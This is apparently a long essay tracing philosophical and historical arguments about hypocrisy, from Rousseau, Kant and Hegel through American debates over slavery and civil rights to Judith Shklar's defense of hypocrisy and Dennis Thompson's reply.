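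Rousseau also conceded in the preface that the arts and sciences, having hatched vices, are needed to keep them from turning into crimes. He believed that a corrupted people never returns to virtue. In the reply to Leszczynski he had already advised against closing the academies, on the ground that people should throw some food to the tigers so that they don't eat the children. In the preface he argued that the arts and sciences cover vice with a varnish that lets less of the poison escape. They destroy virtue but leave a public likeness of it, and he thought even the likeness was a fine thing. Where there are no honest people left, he wrote, it is better to live among rogues than among brigands.

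This is very close to what Leszczynski had said about contagion. In a note in the French text, *Narcisse ou l'amant de lui-même*, Rousseau tries to distinguish the two. He describes the likeness as a certain gentleness of manners, an appearance of order that prevents horrible confusion, and an admiration for beautiful things that keeps good ones from being forgotten altogether. He admits that this is vice wearing the mask of virtue, but argues that a hypocrite wears the mask to deceive and betray, while here vice wears it to escape its horror at seeing itself uncovered.

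If hypocrisy includes misleading oneself, most of these people are hypocrites too, and Rousseau has conceded that their hypocrisy does some good. His attack then covers only those who use a show of virtue as a weapon. Even Cromwell, his favorite example, becomes a doubtful case, because Cromwell may have believed in his own piety.

Rousseau still didn't expect hypocrisy to improve anyone. He mentions one apparent exception to his rule about corrupted peoples, which is Rome. Bandits founded it, and within a few generations their descendants were, in his opinion, the most virtuous people that ever existed. He explains that the bandits did not despise virtue, because they had not yet learned what it was. If so, what prevents reform is contempt for a standard one knows, and a hypocrite who still respects the virtue he feigns has a better chance of reforming than Rousseau gave him in 1751.

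### Kant on acting a part

Immanuel Kant credited Rousseau with curing him of the belief that learning gives human beings their dignity, but he thought better of polite society than Rousseau did. His *Anthropologie in pragmatischer Hinsicht* (1798) has a short section on the moral illusion he considers permissible. According to Falduto and Klemme's *Die Anthropologie im Kontext von Kants kritischer Philosophie* (2015), the book came out of lectures he gave from 1772–73 to 1795–96.

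Kant writes that the more civilized people are, the more they are actors. They put on affection, respect, modesty and unselfishness, but deceive nobody, because everyone understands that the display isn't sincere. Kant approves of this because he thinks that people who act these parts for long enough gradually awaken the real virtues, which then become part of their character. Compliments and warm assurances of friendship are empty at first but gradually lead to real goodwill.

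He compares the virtue in everyday circulation to small change. Only a child takes it for gold, but it is better to have small change than no money at all, and people can eventually exchange it for gold, though at a considerable loss. He is angry with writers who call the coins worthless. One of his examples is a sneer he attributes to Swift, that honesty is a pair of shoes worn out in the mud. (It comes from *A Tale of a Tub*. The Swift of the *Project* would have been on Kant's side.)

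Kant had argued a year earlier that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. He can hold both views because he thinks polite pretense deceives nobody. To lie, a speaker has to offer as true something he believes to be false. A man who signs a letter to a stranger "your obedient servant" doesn't offer the phrase as true, and the stranger doesn't expect him to act as a servant. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant puts this formula among the borderline questions about lying and remarks that it deceives no one.

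The passage is harder to reconcile with Kant's demand for a good will. In the *Groundwork* (1785), he holds that only a good will is good without qualification, and that an action has moral worth only if the agent does it because it is right. A shopkeeper who charges fair prices to keep his customers acts as duty requires but earns no moral credit. Acted kindness earns none either. Kant can answer that it is a preparation, since someone who has practiced paying attention to other people has fewer bad habits to overcome. But in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), he had insisted that gradual reform of habits makes nobody morally good, and that becoming good takes a revolution in one's whole way of thinking. On that view, years of acting can make this revolution easier but cannot replace it.

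Kant had explained the improvement differently in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), where he wrote that people have become somewhat more moral through their tendency to hide their faults. Nobody could see through the show of respectability, so everyone took the good examples around him for genuine and learned from them. On this account the improvement depends on deception. Kant concluded that the deception should be temporary, because once people have real principles it will corrupt the heart unless they fight it.

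In Kant's later book nobody is fooled, so it is less clear what onlookers could learn. The small girl in Mandeville's nursery learned to curtsy because she alone believed the praise. Perhaps the actor changes through practice, or the person who receives a kindness returns it sincerely, but Kant gives no examples of either.

Kant also held that nobody can know whether an action came from a good motive. *Kant on Moral Illusion and Appraisal of Others* (2017) connects this with his tolerance of pretense. It argues that we have a duty to represent other people's actions as good, while knowing that we may be mistaken, because we owe them some care for their moral well-being. Kant allows no such indulgence toward oneself. He says we must tear away the veil with which self-love covers our own faults. He is stricter here than Rousseau, who in 1753 tolerated a mask that keeps the wearer from seeing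 himself.

Kant's defense is a good answer to the complaint about politeness that began the dispute, but it does very little against Rousseau's attack on deceitful hypocrites. Caesar's assassins needed Caesar to believe them, and the thief in livery is more like a forger than a man spending small change. Kant's permission doesn't cover Leszczynski's hypocrite either, because the vicious man's mask can protect weak souls from his example only if it fools them.

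### Hegel on conviction

Earlier writers in this dispute had assumed that everyone, including the hypocrite, knew what virtue was. G. W. F. Hegel thought that this assumption was disappearing in his own time, and that hypocrisy could disappear with it.

In section 140 of *Philosophy of Right* (1821), Hegel begins with acting on a bad conscience. A person knows what is right, if only by feeling, wills something that conflicts with it, and compares the two, so he is aware of willing something evil. The hypocrite adds falsehood by presenting his evil act to others as good and posing as conscientious or pious. He may also justify the act to himself by citing his good conduct on other occasions or any good reason he can find. Hegel calls deceiving others hypocrisy and treats deceiving oneself as a stage beyond it.

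Hegel does not think that a person needs a bad conscience to be guilty. He borrows a joke from Blaise Pascal, who was mocking Jesuit moralists. If people sin only when they know they are sinning, then half-sinners, who still have some love of virtue, will go to hell, while thorough sinners will cheat the devil by giving themselves up to him entirely. On that theory, a hypocrite would go to hell for the respect for virtue that his defenders count in his favor.

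Hegel then describes a series of doctrines that leave more and more to the individual. Probabilism, which some Catholic casuists taught, let a person act with an easy conscience if he could find one good reason, such as the opinion of a single theologian, even when he knew that others disagreed. Hegel still considers this a form of hypocrisy, because the person claims that the reason decided the matter when he chose the reason himself. People who judge acts by the good intentions behind them no longer need a theologian's opinion. A man can justify stealing to help the poor, or running from battle to look after his family, and it takes very little intelligence to find a good intention behind any crime. Finally, people say openly that an act is right if the person doing it is convinced that it is.

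A murder in 1819 had made it a practical question whether sincere conviction excuses wrongdoing. Karl Sand, a theology student, stabbed to death the playwright August von Kotzebue, whom he considered an enemy of the German nation. The Berlin theologian Wilhelm de Wette wrote to Sand's mother that the firmness and purity of her son's conviction excused his error. Sand was not a hypocrite, and if conviction is the test, he was not a wrongdoer either.

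According to Hegel, the charge of hypocrisy, once frequent, had become rare because people had come to judge acts by the conviction behind them. People who make the charge assume that some acts are wrong in themselves and that the offender knows it, since he knows the outward forms of piety and honesty well enough to misuse them. If conviction alone decides whether an act is right, "there is no longer any hypocrisy or immorality at all".

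Defenders of conviction could reply that a conviction may be mistaken. Hegel thinks this trivializes crime by treating it as an ordinary mistake, like being wrong about whether one ate fresh or pickled cabbage yesterday. He adds that anyone who relies on conviction has to admit that his accusers are right too if they are just as convinced, and their justice can only seem to him like force. Hegel ends the series with the ironist, who knows the moral law and thinks he is its master, free to keep it or remake it as he pleases.

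Unlike the ironist, a hypocrite at least recognizes a standard that he didn't make. This is a guarded version of the evidential claim, since it credits him with knowing the good but not with loving it. Hegel had addressed the idea of homage more directly in *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807), where he sided with Rousseau, arguing that someone who uses virtue as a mask shows contempt for it by treating it as a tool. But he was just as harsh on the accuser. A person who condemns hypocrites and never acts himself is also pretending, because he wants others to accept his fine judgments in place of deeds. Waggish's *We’re All Bozos on This Bus* quotes Judith Shklar, a political theorist who later drew on this part of Hegel, on the "mutual admiration society" that someone who talks in this way can always find.

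Hegel also disliked the search for low motives behind good deeds, at which La Rochefoucauld and Mandeville had excelled. A man who achieves something great usually gets satisfaction from it, and often fame, but Hegel denies that this makes either one his real aim. He says people used to ask only whether a man was honest and did his duty, and now they insist on looking into his heart. If Hegel is right, some of the virtue that Mandeville called counterfeit was real.

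Hegel's discussion exposes a weakness in Rousseau's preference for open vice. Cartouche knew that he was a bandit, so a priest trying to convert him could appeal to what he already believed. Sand thought he had done right, so a priest would first have had to persuade him that he had anything to repent. Rousseau's hope for repentance therefore depends on criminals like Cartouche. So does his hope for trust, because people can learn to avoid the wicked only while they roughly agree about who the wicked are.

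But Hegel exaggerates when he says that judging by conviction does away with hypocrisy. When people judge one another by sincerity, some will pretend to be sincere. Polly, the geologist who took the job with BP, says she is convinced that taking it was right, but her friends can still doubt her. If they judge only by conviction, they can't say that taking the job was wrong, only that she is lying, perhaps to herself, about why she took it.

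Hegel also gives no evidence that hypocrites behave better than people who follow their convictions. He ranks hypocrisy as a less extreme form of evil because the hypocrite still recognizes an objective standard, not because hypocrites do less harm. So he gives no reason to doubt Rousseau's complaint that a mask of virtue helps the wicked betray the good.

Hegel also allows that the standards of a whole society can become hollow. When the accepted morality no longer satisfies better people, as he believed had happened in Athens in Socrates' time, they may turn inward and look for what is right in themselves. Rousseau was sure that he lived in such a time. He wrote in the preface to *Narcissus* that polite society had replaced the fear of seeming wicked with the fear of seeming ridiculous. If that was true of Paris in 1753, many of its hypocrites were honoring fashion rather than virtue.

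## Slavery, civil rights and the ideals of the American Declaration, 1776–1963

Swift and Kant both expected people who keep professing a standard to grow into it, but neither could name anyone who had. Writers who make the same claim about whole societies usually cite the United States as their example. In July 1776 the Continental Congress declared that all men are created equal. Thomas Jefferson, who drafted the Declaration, and many of the other signers owned slaves. Slavery lasted until 1865 and legal segregation until the 1960s, and many opponents of both appealed to the Declaration.

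The charge of hypocrisy is slightly older than the Declaration. In 1774 the first Continental Congress denounced Britain's punitive response to the Boston Tea Party, and Lord North's government asked the English writer Samuel Johnson for a reply. According to Harvard Library's *Later Johnson*, Johnson was a fierce opponent of slavery. In his pamphlet *Taxation No Tyranny* (1775), he asked why one heard "the loudest yelps for liberty among the drivers of negroes". North's ministers made him cut several passages they considered excessive but kept this one. They had no plan to free anyone, but the jibe suited them because it made the colonists' demands look ridiculous. People who point out hypocrisy may want better conduct, but they may only want to discredit what the hypocrite says.

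### Douglass and the claim of the excluded

Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, spoke in Rochester, New York, on 5 July 1852, after a minister read the Declaration aloud. In *What to the Slave is the Fourth of July?*, Douglass praised the signers as brave men and called the principles of the Declaration "saving principles". He then told his audience that their celebration was a sham to a slave, because the day reminded him more than any other of the injustice done to him.

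Douglass refused to argue that a man is entitled to liberty, telling his audience, "You have already declared it." He also refused to argue that a slave is a man, since the slaveholders had conceded this in their laws. Virginia had seventy-two crimes for which a Black man could hang, and only two of them carried the same penalty for a white man. Southern states forbade anyone to teach slaves to read, but had no such laws about cattle. His listeners had therefore already accepted one premise in the Declaration and the other in the statute books, and they could deny that slaves were entitled to liberty only by giving up one of them.

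This speech suggests how a declared ideal can help the people it excludes. They can demand that it be applied to them without first having to establish the principle. When they do, the gap between the ideal and the practice harms those in power. Douglass told Americans that slavery destroyed their moral power abroad, where people could see them toast Hungarian refugees while hunting people fleeing slavery at home. Those in power can then change their conduct to match the ideal, reinterpret the ideal so that it never covered the case, or renounce it. Governments that sign human rights treaties and break them have the same choices.

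A government accused of hypocrisy improves people's treatment only if it conforms to its professed ideals, and that isn't always the easiest response. The more a country's wealth depends on a practice, the more its rulers will sacrifice to keep it. They can also put up with the embarrassment, as American governments did for decades.

### Lincoln and the narrowing of the Declaration

In the *Dred Scott Decision* (1857), the Supreme Court ruled against Dred Scott, an enslaved man who had sued for his freedom. The majority held that a Black man could not sue in the federal courts, and that Congress could not ban slavery in the western territories. In his opinion, Chief Justice Roger Taney granted that the Declaration's words "would seem to embrace the whole human family". But he argued that the signers could not have meant this, because their conduct would then have been "utterly and flagrantly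 inconsistent" with their principles.

Taney inferred what the signers professed from how they behaved. By this method, nobody could be found hypocritical, because any mismatch between words and conduct would be taken to mean that we had misunderstood the words. Stephen Douglas, a senator from Illinois, similarly said the signers had meant that British subjects in America were equal to British subjects in Britain.

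Abraham Lincoln replied to both men in a speech at Springfield, Illinois, on 26 June 1857, printed in the *Collected Works of Abraham Lincoln. Volume 2* (1953). He pointed out that the signers had not made all white people equal either, so Taney's argument would exclude most white people too. Lincoln said the signers thought men equal only in certain rights, among them life and liberty, and not in every respect. In his account, they had no power to give everyone those rights at once, but they declared them so that enforcement could follow as circumstances allowed. They set up "a standard maxim for free society" that people would keep working toward and that would be "constantly approximated" though never perfectly attained.

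Lincoln argued that the Declaration's statement that all men are created equal was of no practical use in separating from Britain, and concluded that its drafters had included it for the future. His argument is ingenious but not conclusive, because men who were throwing off a king had an immediate use for a principle that denied any man a natural right to rule others.

The same speech contains strong evidence against constant approximation, because by Lincoln's account the country had been moving away from its ideal. Taney had assumed that white Americans thought better of Black people in 1857 than in 1776, and Lincoln said the truth was nearly the opposite. New Jersey and North Carolina had taken the vote away from free Black men, New York had restricted it, and he knew of no additional state that had granted it. Masters could once free their slaves at will, but state laws now made this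 almost impossible. Congress had once kept slavery out of new territories, but the Court now said it had no power to do so. Lincoln compared the slave to a prisoner behind a lock with a hundred keys, each held by a different man. He also said that people now sneered at the Declaration, which everyone had once held sacred.

Lincoln applied the maxim narrowly. He told the crowd that a Black woman was his equal in her right to eat the bread she earned, but not in some other respects, and he hoped that Black Americans would settle in Africa. Two years earlier he had even preferred open vice to hypocrisy, a view Rousseau would have approved. House Divided, a history site at Dickinson College, quotes a letter of August 1855 in which Lincoln imagines the anti-immigrant Know-Nothing party in power, excluding foreigners and Catholics, as well as Black people, from "all men". In that case, he wrote,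 he would rather emigrate to Russia, "where despotism can be taken pure" and without hypocrisy. But by leaving he would have given up the Declaration as an argument against slavery, and by 1857 he was fighting to keep that argument.

### Stephens and open avowal

On 21 March 1861, Alexander Stephens, the vice president of the Confederacy, explained its new constitution to a crowd in Savannah, Georgia. In the reporter's text of his *Corner Stone Speech*, Stephens says that Jefferson and most leading statesmen of Jefferson's time believed slavery was wrong in principle and would somehow pass away. He says they were mistaken because they assumed that the races were equal. The Confederacy, he says, rested on "exactly the opposite idea", and its cornerstone was "that the negro is not equal to the white man".

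Stephens agreed with Lincoln, against Taney, about what the founders had professed. His agreement is good evidence for Lincoln's reading because he could have used Taney's to defend slavery.

This is a nearly pure case of renunciation, in which the hypocrisy ended and slavery went on as before. Douglass had told his audience in Rochester that they had already declared the slave's right to liberty, but nobody could say that to the Confederate government. Stephens compared abolitionists to madmen who reason correctly from a false premise, and granted that if the races were equal, the abolitionists' conclusions would be "logical and just". His disagreement with them therefore rested on a question of fact, on which he might have been persuaded. But he thought the matter settled, and likened the doctrine of racial inequality to the discoveries of Galileo and Harvey. Like Karl Sand, whose sincerity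 impressed de Wette, Stephens seems to have been convinced that he was right.

The Confederacy's open defense of slavery did not free anyone by itself. Someone who prefers open vice could point out that slavery survived eighty-five years of hypocrisy after the Declaration and only four years of candor, but it ended so soon because the Confederacy lost a war, which the North at first fought to preserve the Union. If the South had won, its candor would not have helped the slaves. After the defeat, Stephens wrote a long history that traced the war to a dispute about the nature of the federal government. He now had to persuade readers who would not accept slavery as a cornerstone, and his change of emphasis is at least evidence of what he thought they respected.

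### Myrdal's dilemma and King's promissory note

After the Civil War, constitutional amendments abolished slavery, promised equal protection of the laws and barred racial limits on voting. By the early twentieth century, Southern states had segregated public life and kept most Black citizens from the polls. The Carnegie Corporation, a foundation, brought in the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal to study the subject. His *An American Dilemma* (1944) describes a conflict inside white Americans between a shared belief in liberty and equality, which he calls the American Creed, and their local interests, jealousies and prejudices. Myrdal thought the nation had settled the question in principle long ago, and that its treatment of Black citizens was "a century-long lag of public morals".

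Myrdal did not think hypocrisy explained the gap between America's ideals and its treatment of Black people. "The true hypocrite sins in secret," he wrote, whereas Americans publicize their faults, and white Americans had been the most emphatic critics of that treatment. He is right that segregation was no secret, but people can also mislead themselves. He believed that when Americans recited the Declaration on national holidays, they tried to forget about Black people, and if they could not, they fell back on a vague idea that Black people were biologically inferior. This self-deception is close to hypocrisy as defined here, even if everyone knows about the segregation.

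An unmet ideal can also do harm. Myrdal argued that the American Creed works against the belief in racial inferiority but also creates a need for that belief as an excuse. People who hold that all men have equal rights but deny some men those rights need a reason for the exception, and race is nearly the only one available. He thought a nation less devoted to democracy could have kept a caste system with less racism. If so, reinterpreting the ideal to fit the practice is worse than a delay in meeting it, because the excuse can outlive the practice, as the belief in Black inferiority outlived slavery. Still, such beliefs can arise without a creed of equality. Some Russian noblemen believed that their own bones were white and their serfs' bones were black.

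Most objections to Myrdal concern how much influence the Creed has. Oliver Cromwell Cox (1948), in a chapter also called *An American Dilemma*, denied that Americans share one creed and stressed the barriers that a ruling class puts up. Campbell (1961), in *Moral Discomfort and Racial Segregation*, used students at a southern university to test the assumption that segregation causes a great deal of guilt. He argued that this was a drastic simplification because the Creed is not the only set of norms that applies. A white student whose family, church and friends all approve of segregation may feel that he is living up to his standards.

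The novelist Ralph Ellison (1964), in his review *An American Dilemma*, welcomed Myrdal's account of how prejudice disguises a moral conflict. But he argued that the solution lies only partly in the white man's free will, and that Myrdal avoids the question of who holds power. He also rejected Myrdal's view that Black life consists mainly of reactions to white pressure. According to the encyclopedia entry *American Dilemma*, custom and discrimination forced leading Black scholars such as Ralph Bunche and Kenneth Clark to work on Myrdal's study as his racial subordinates.

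At the March on Washington on 28 August 1963, Martin Luther King Jr. said that when the founders wrote the Constitution and the Declaration, they signed "a promissory note to which every American was to fall heir". He said the country had defaulted on that note and had given Black citizens a check that came back marked "insufficient funds".

King's promissory note differs from Lincoln's maxim in two ways. A note has a due date, whereas people can keep approaching a maxim forever. A man who signs a note also owes the money whether or not he meant to pay, so Taney's question about what the signers privately intended no longer matters. But the holder still needs a way to collect. King had spent the spring of 1963 in Birmingham, Alabama, where Black residents boycotted stores and marched, and the police turned dogs and fire hoses on them in front of cameras. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act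 in 1964 and the Voting Rights Act in 1965.

### How much the ideal explains

If the Declaration improved conduct, it did so slowly. The Thirteenth Amendment came eighty-nine years after it, and the Civil Rights Act ninety-nine years after that. Before the amendment, the number of people enslaved in the United States grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860, and dealers sold perhaps a million people from the eastern seaboard to cotton lands to the west. Many other things changed over those two centuries, and some of them could have ended slavery or segregation without the Declaration.

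Southern slavery ended because Union armies, with about 180,000 Black soldiers in their ranks, defeated the Confederacy. Many slaves had fled to Union lines without waiting for white opinion to change. Afterward, in Ellison's account, the North lost interest in Black Americans once it had secured the conditions for industrial growth, because their claims stood in the way of trade and reconciliation with the South. The Declaration's ideal had not changed between 1865 and 1880, so it can't explain both the advance and the retreat. In the 1950s Black Americans had new allies of convenience in Washington. The Justice Department told the Supreme Court that segregation was supplying the Soviet Union with propaganda. Douglass had made the same point about moral power abroad, though the foreign audience was now more dangerous.

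The ideal still had effects. Myrdal held that ideals and economic causes affect each other, and that nobody should treat ideals as a mere by-product. Soviet propaganda about segregation was effective partly because Americans claimed to stand for equality. Ellison himself wrote that Black protesters' strongest weapon was their hold on the conscience of Northern whites. But the same ideal was available in decades when appeals to that conscience failed.

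Americans also used the ideal to feel better about themselves. Douglass quoted the English clergyman Sydney Smith's remark that men seldom praise their fathers' virtues except to excuse some folly or wickedness of their own. George Washington had freed his slaves in his will, Douglass said, and now slave traders were claiming him as their father. Congress had outlawed the foreign slave trade as piracy, and the navy kept a squadron off Africa to stop it, yet selling people from Virginia to the cotton states was considered a respectable business. Opposing the foreign trade may have made it easier to tolerate the domestic one. Myrdal observed a milder complacency in his own time, a "bright fatalism" that let Americans live happily with contradictions because they trusted that things would work out in the end. Lincoln's maxim can encourage the same trust in people who forget he also said they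 must labor for the ideal.

Other slave societies show that a country can abolish slavery without a declaration of equality. Britain had a king and a hereditary House of Lords when Parliament voted in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire. Douglass credited the English churches, which had led the campaign, while most American churches opposed abolition. Most of the slaveholders also lived an ocean away, and the government paid them twenty million pounds. Russia, where Lincoln had expected to find despotism without hypocrisy, freed its serfs before the United States freed its slaves. The tsar signed the decree in March 1861, less than three weeks before Stephens spoke in Savannah.

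A declaration of rights is not enough to end slavery. The French proclaimed the rights of man in 1789 but abolished slavery in their colonies only in 1794, after the slaves of Saint-Domingue had risen and fought for their freedom. Napoleon restored slavery in 1802, and it lasted until 1848. Verso Books' *Liberalism and racial slavery*, an extract from the philosopher Domenico Losurdo, calls the growth of liberalism and of racial slavery a "twin birth". Losurdo cites James Madison, a slaveholder, who said that the most oppressive dominion of man over man had arisen in "the most enlightened period of time". The fact that liberalism and racial slavery grew together doesn't prove that either caused the other, but it is evidence against the idea that declaring liberty soon makes slavery untenable.

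These countries differ in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of an ideal. A comparison between American states is better. In 1776 Virginia adopted a declaration of rights that called all men equally free by nature, but its authors added a phrase about entering "into a state of society" so that it would not cover slaves. Massachusetts put a similar declaration in its constitution in 1780, and within three years its chief justice told a jury that slavery was inconsistent with it. About two in five Virginians were slaves, while Black people made up fewer than one in fifty of the inhabitants of Massachusetts. Where freeing people cost little, judges took the words at face value, and where it would have cost a great deal, politicians wrote an exception. The words still seem to have mattered in Massachusetts, because slavery had been just as marginal there for over a century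 and the courts had let it stand. (Some Quakers and others had opposed slavery before the Revolution, so the Declaration's generation cannot take all the credit.)

Even a favorable reading of this history supports a defense of professing unmet ideals more than a defense of hypocrisy. Douglass took his premise from the Declaration, but he used it by exposing the pretense, declaring that "the hypocrisy of the nation must be exposed". He could have made the same speech if the signers had admitted that slavery violated their principles and that they were not ready to give it up.

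The delegates to Congress might not have been able to agree on an admission about slavery, however. Jefferson's draft of the Declaration attacked the slave trade and blamed the king for it. Congress removed the passage, and Jefferson later wrote that it did so to please South Carolina and Georgia. Delegates who would not sign that complaint were unlikely to sign an admission about slavery itself. They did sign the general sentence about equality, perhaps because it did not mention slavery.

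## Judith Shklar's defense of hypocrisy and her critics, 1979–1997

In 1979 Judith Shklar, a political theorist at Harvard, published the essay "Let Us Not Be Hypocritical", which she revised as the second chapter of *Ordinary Vices* (1984), a book about cruelty, hypocrisy, snobbery, betrayal and misanthropy. Shklar agreed that hypocrisy is a vice, but she objected to antihypocrisy, which means treating hypocrisy as the worst vice and making a practice of unmasking it. She remarked that hypocrisy remains "the only unforgivable sin", especially among people who can explain away almost every other vice (quoted in Tillyris, *The Virtue of Vice*, 2015).

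### Putting cruelty first

Shklar thought cruelty was worse than hypocrisy, a ranking she took from the French writers Montaigne and Montesquieu. Hall (2023) reports in *Complacent and Conservative?* that she first defined cruelty as willfully inflicting physical pain on a weaker being to cause anguish and fear, and later included emotional pain. The traditional seven deadly sins include pride, envy and lust but not cruelty. Sins are offenses against God, who sees into the heart, so a false show of devotion is a grave matter. Shklar looked instead at what people do to one another, especially what governments do to the people they rule. If cruelty comes first, what happens to a hypocrite's victims matters more than the state of his heart.

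In *Putting Cruelty First*, an essay in the archive of Dissent, Shklar describes Montaigne's horror at the Spaniards in the New World, who slaughtered people for gold "with hypocritical talk of conversions". For Shklar the slaughter is the main evil, and candor would not have saved anyone. Someone who thinks hypocrisy is the worst vice might find a conqueror less repulsive if he admitted that he only wanted gold. But Shklar doesn't excuse the talk of conversion, which gave the conquerors a respectable reason to carry on. Her ranking therefore makes most hypocrisy a minor vice but still condemns hypocrisy that serves cruelty.

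In his 1985 review, *Resisting the avalanche*, the English philosopher Bernard Williams called the book wise and clever, and observed that Shklar's ranking of the vices and her politics support each other. Her liberalism explains why the vices should stand in this order, and a reader who already thinks cruelty matters most will lean toward a politics like hers. Williams meant this as praise, but a critic who believes that insincere worship endangers souls can reject both the ranking and the politics.

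Shklar's best answer to such a believer is historical. In *Judith Shklar's Subversive Genealogies*, Gambino (2018) explains that Shklar traced liberalism to the cruelties of the religious civil wars in early modern Europe. Those wars gave even devout people a reason to fear rulers who punish the wrong faith, because any of them could end up on the losing side.

The ranking shows only that hypocrisy isn't the worst vice. Greed also ranks below cruelty, but that is no reason to welcome it. To show that democracies should tolerate hypocrisy, Shklar also had to argue that hunting for it does harm and that some pretense does good.

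### Antihypocrisy as a weapon

You can show that an opponent is inconsistent using only his own words and some evidence of what he did, whereas showing that he is wrong requires a premise he accepts. If Anna condemns factory farming but secretly eats the meat, a colleague who sees nothing wrong with the practice may be unable to refute her, but he can embarrass her with a photograph of her dinner. Others may then stop listening to her, although the photograph has no bearing on how farmers should treat animals.

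Shklar thought that political opponents resort to accusing each other of hypocrisy when they share no morality. Nyhan (2005), in *Judith Shklar on hypocrisy*, reproduces her account of how "hawks" and "doves" argue during a war. The dove says the hawk talks of military necessity to protect his party's fortunes. The hawk says the dove is a moral show-off who hides a private weakness behind fanatical public displays. Neither can change the other's mind about war, so each tries to discredit the other's motives.

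Shklar found the same pattern in the twelfth-century quarrel between Thomas Becket, Archbishop of Canterbury, and the English barons. Becket no longer saw war as the noblest sport of gentlemen, and the barons were disgusted by wars for royal profit. She wrote that in such disputes contempt for hypocrisy is "the only common ground that remains", which is why the accusation is so effective. Nyhan thought of this passage in 2005, when Americans on both sides of the fight over Terri Schiavo, a brain-damaged woman on a feeding tube, were calling each other hypocrites. He added that politicians and pundits routinely manufacture such charges.

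Shklar argued that one accusation of hypocrisy invites another, because an accuser implies that he is sincere himself and the accused can hit back by finding one lapse. She drew on Hegel, who had said that the accuser is usually pretending too. Politicians are especially easy targets because they have to persuade people who want different things. In a passage that Berkowitz (1997) quotes in *The Politic Moralist*, Shklar calls this the paradox of liberal democracy. Persuasion requires "a certain amount of dissimulation" from every speaker, while open competition encourages all parties to accuse one another of it, which makes hypocrisy look more common and more important than it is. Behavioral Scientist's *Our Hypocrisy Blind Spot* quotes her on the result: "Democracy generates disappointment, and a sense of always being deceived."

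Shklar exaggerates how little the two sides share. A hawk and a dove disagree about war, but both would condemn a minister who started one to win an election. The dove's accusation of hypocrisy may be unfair, but it is also relevant to whether the war is necessary. Citizens usually can't read the intelligence reports, so evidence that the minister is lying about his motives gives them some reason to doubt his case for war.

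Shklar's own distinctions are also compatible with Frederick Douglass's charge of hypocrisy. She separates a failure to live up to one's own standards from a failure to meet "mutually recognized obligations". Douglass's charge was of the second kind, because he and his audience in Rochester both accepted the principle of the Declaration of Independence. He exposed their hypocrisy to force an argument about slavery, whereas Shklar's hawk and dove accuse each other of hypocrisy because they have given up arguing about the war.

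### Cruelty and misanthropy

Shklar also thought that people who hate hypocrisy above everything tend to become cruel or to despise mankind. In Molière's comedy *The Misanthrope* (1666), Alceste demands complete sincerity from everyone and ignores the objection that society would fall apart if people were wholly frank. He ends the play alone, as the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Is Not a Face Quite Different from a Mask?* points out.

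Her philosophical example is Friedrich Nietzsche. According to Gambino, she thought liberals should read him because he understood the cruelty beneath their morality and codes of justice. But she believed his brilliance at unmasking led him into raging misanthropy and contempt for liberal democracy, which helped bring on some of the political disasters of the twentieth century.

Hardly anyone is completely sincere, so a person who judges everyone by sincerity finds guilt everywhere. He may withdraw in disgust, as Molière's Alceste does. He may come to admire brutal men because they don't pretend, as Rousseau nearly did when he preferred great criminals to hypocrites. If he has power, he may start punishing suspected hypocrites, who can't prove their innocence by behaving well because a skilled hypocrite would do the same. The philosopher Hannah Arendt argued in *On Revolution* (1963) that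 a war on hypocrisy turned Robespierre's dictatorship into the Reign of Terror.

But a stage character, one philosopher and one revolution can't show how often hatred of hypocrisy ends this way. France in 1793 was also fighting foreign armies and a civil war, so its leaders had other reasons to see traitors everywhere. Many people expose hypocrites without becoming cruel or bitter. Molière himself did it in *Tartuffe*, a comedy about a swindler who pretends to be devout to take over a rich man's household.

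### Pretended respect

The citizens of a liberal democracy are unequal in wealth, education and power, and many dislike one another. In Shklar's account, Americans still deal with each other every day as if social standing made no difference. Many don't believe this, and some don't even believe that everyone deserves a minimum of respect. But most people act as if they did, and she thought their conduct was what counted. She doubted that anyone who cares about equality would want people to be as frank in public about race and religion as they are in private.

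One of Shklar's favorable examples is Benjamin Franklin, who admitted in his autobiography that he had acquired the appearance of humility but not much of the reality. He replaced words like "certainly" and "undoubtedly" with phrases like "I conceive" or "it so appears to me at present". He found that his opinions met less resistance and he was less embarrassed when he was wrong.

Kant had defended polite pretense on the ground that it deceives nobody, but Shklar's defense covers some real deception. A cleaner knows that many rich people look down on cleaners, but if her employer always greets her as an equal, she doesn't know whether he does. His pretense spares her a daily insult and lets her disagree with him or ask for something without first defending her dignity. Shklar also expects less of the pretender than Kant did. Even if the employer despises the cleaner for thirty years, his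 hypocrisy still protects her as long as he never shows his contempt.

This argument is a version of the political claim that free public life requires some pretense. It doesn't depend on the tribute claim, because the employer may honor no ideal of equality and merely fear a bad reputation. Shklar concludes that hypocrisy is "one of the few vices that bolsters liberal democracy" (quoted in Thompson, *Hypocrisy and Democracy*, 2004).

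It also follows that a government should not try to abolish hypocrisy. According to a retrospective on the book in Times Higher Education, hypocrisy lets people wear masks and play roles, and public measures against it would be highly problematic in a liberal democracy. Officials would have to find out what citizens really think, and Shklar feared officials with that power much more than she feared hypocrites.

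For the same reason, Shklar would not let a government demand hypocrisy. Discussing Kant in *Ordinary Vices*, she says that liberal government never promised to make people good, only to remove the worst obstacles to their trying. Demanding more would revive the "pious pretenses and pious cruelties" of religious establishments. Swift's *Project*, which would have made piety a condition of office, is a clear example of what she opposed. Franklin, by contrast, chose his own pretense and could have dropped it without losing his livelihood.

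Pretended respect can still conceal serious harm. A landlord who tells a Black applicant that he rents only to white people has given him evidence for a lawsuit. A more polite landlord says that someone took the apartment that morning. In 1977 the US housing department had to send matched pairs of Black and white applicants to landlords and agents in forty metropolitan areas to measure how often this kind of discrimination happened. Shklar could rightly reply that the polite landlord at least spares the applicant an insult, but a wrong that the victim can't detect is harder to stop. Her defense is strongest where contempt itself is the main injury, and weaker where good manners hide the loss of a home or a job.

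### Thompson on accountability

Dennis Thompson, another Harvard political theorist, answered Shklar in an essay that also appears in *Liberalism without Illusions*, a 1996 collection on her work. Her praise of hypocrisy surprised him because he thought no theorist had insisted more consistently on accountability. To hold leaders accountable, citizens need truthful information about what those leaders and their opponents have done and intend to do. Hypocrisy is a form of deception, and Thompson writes that no vice is more dangerous to democracy than deceit.

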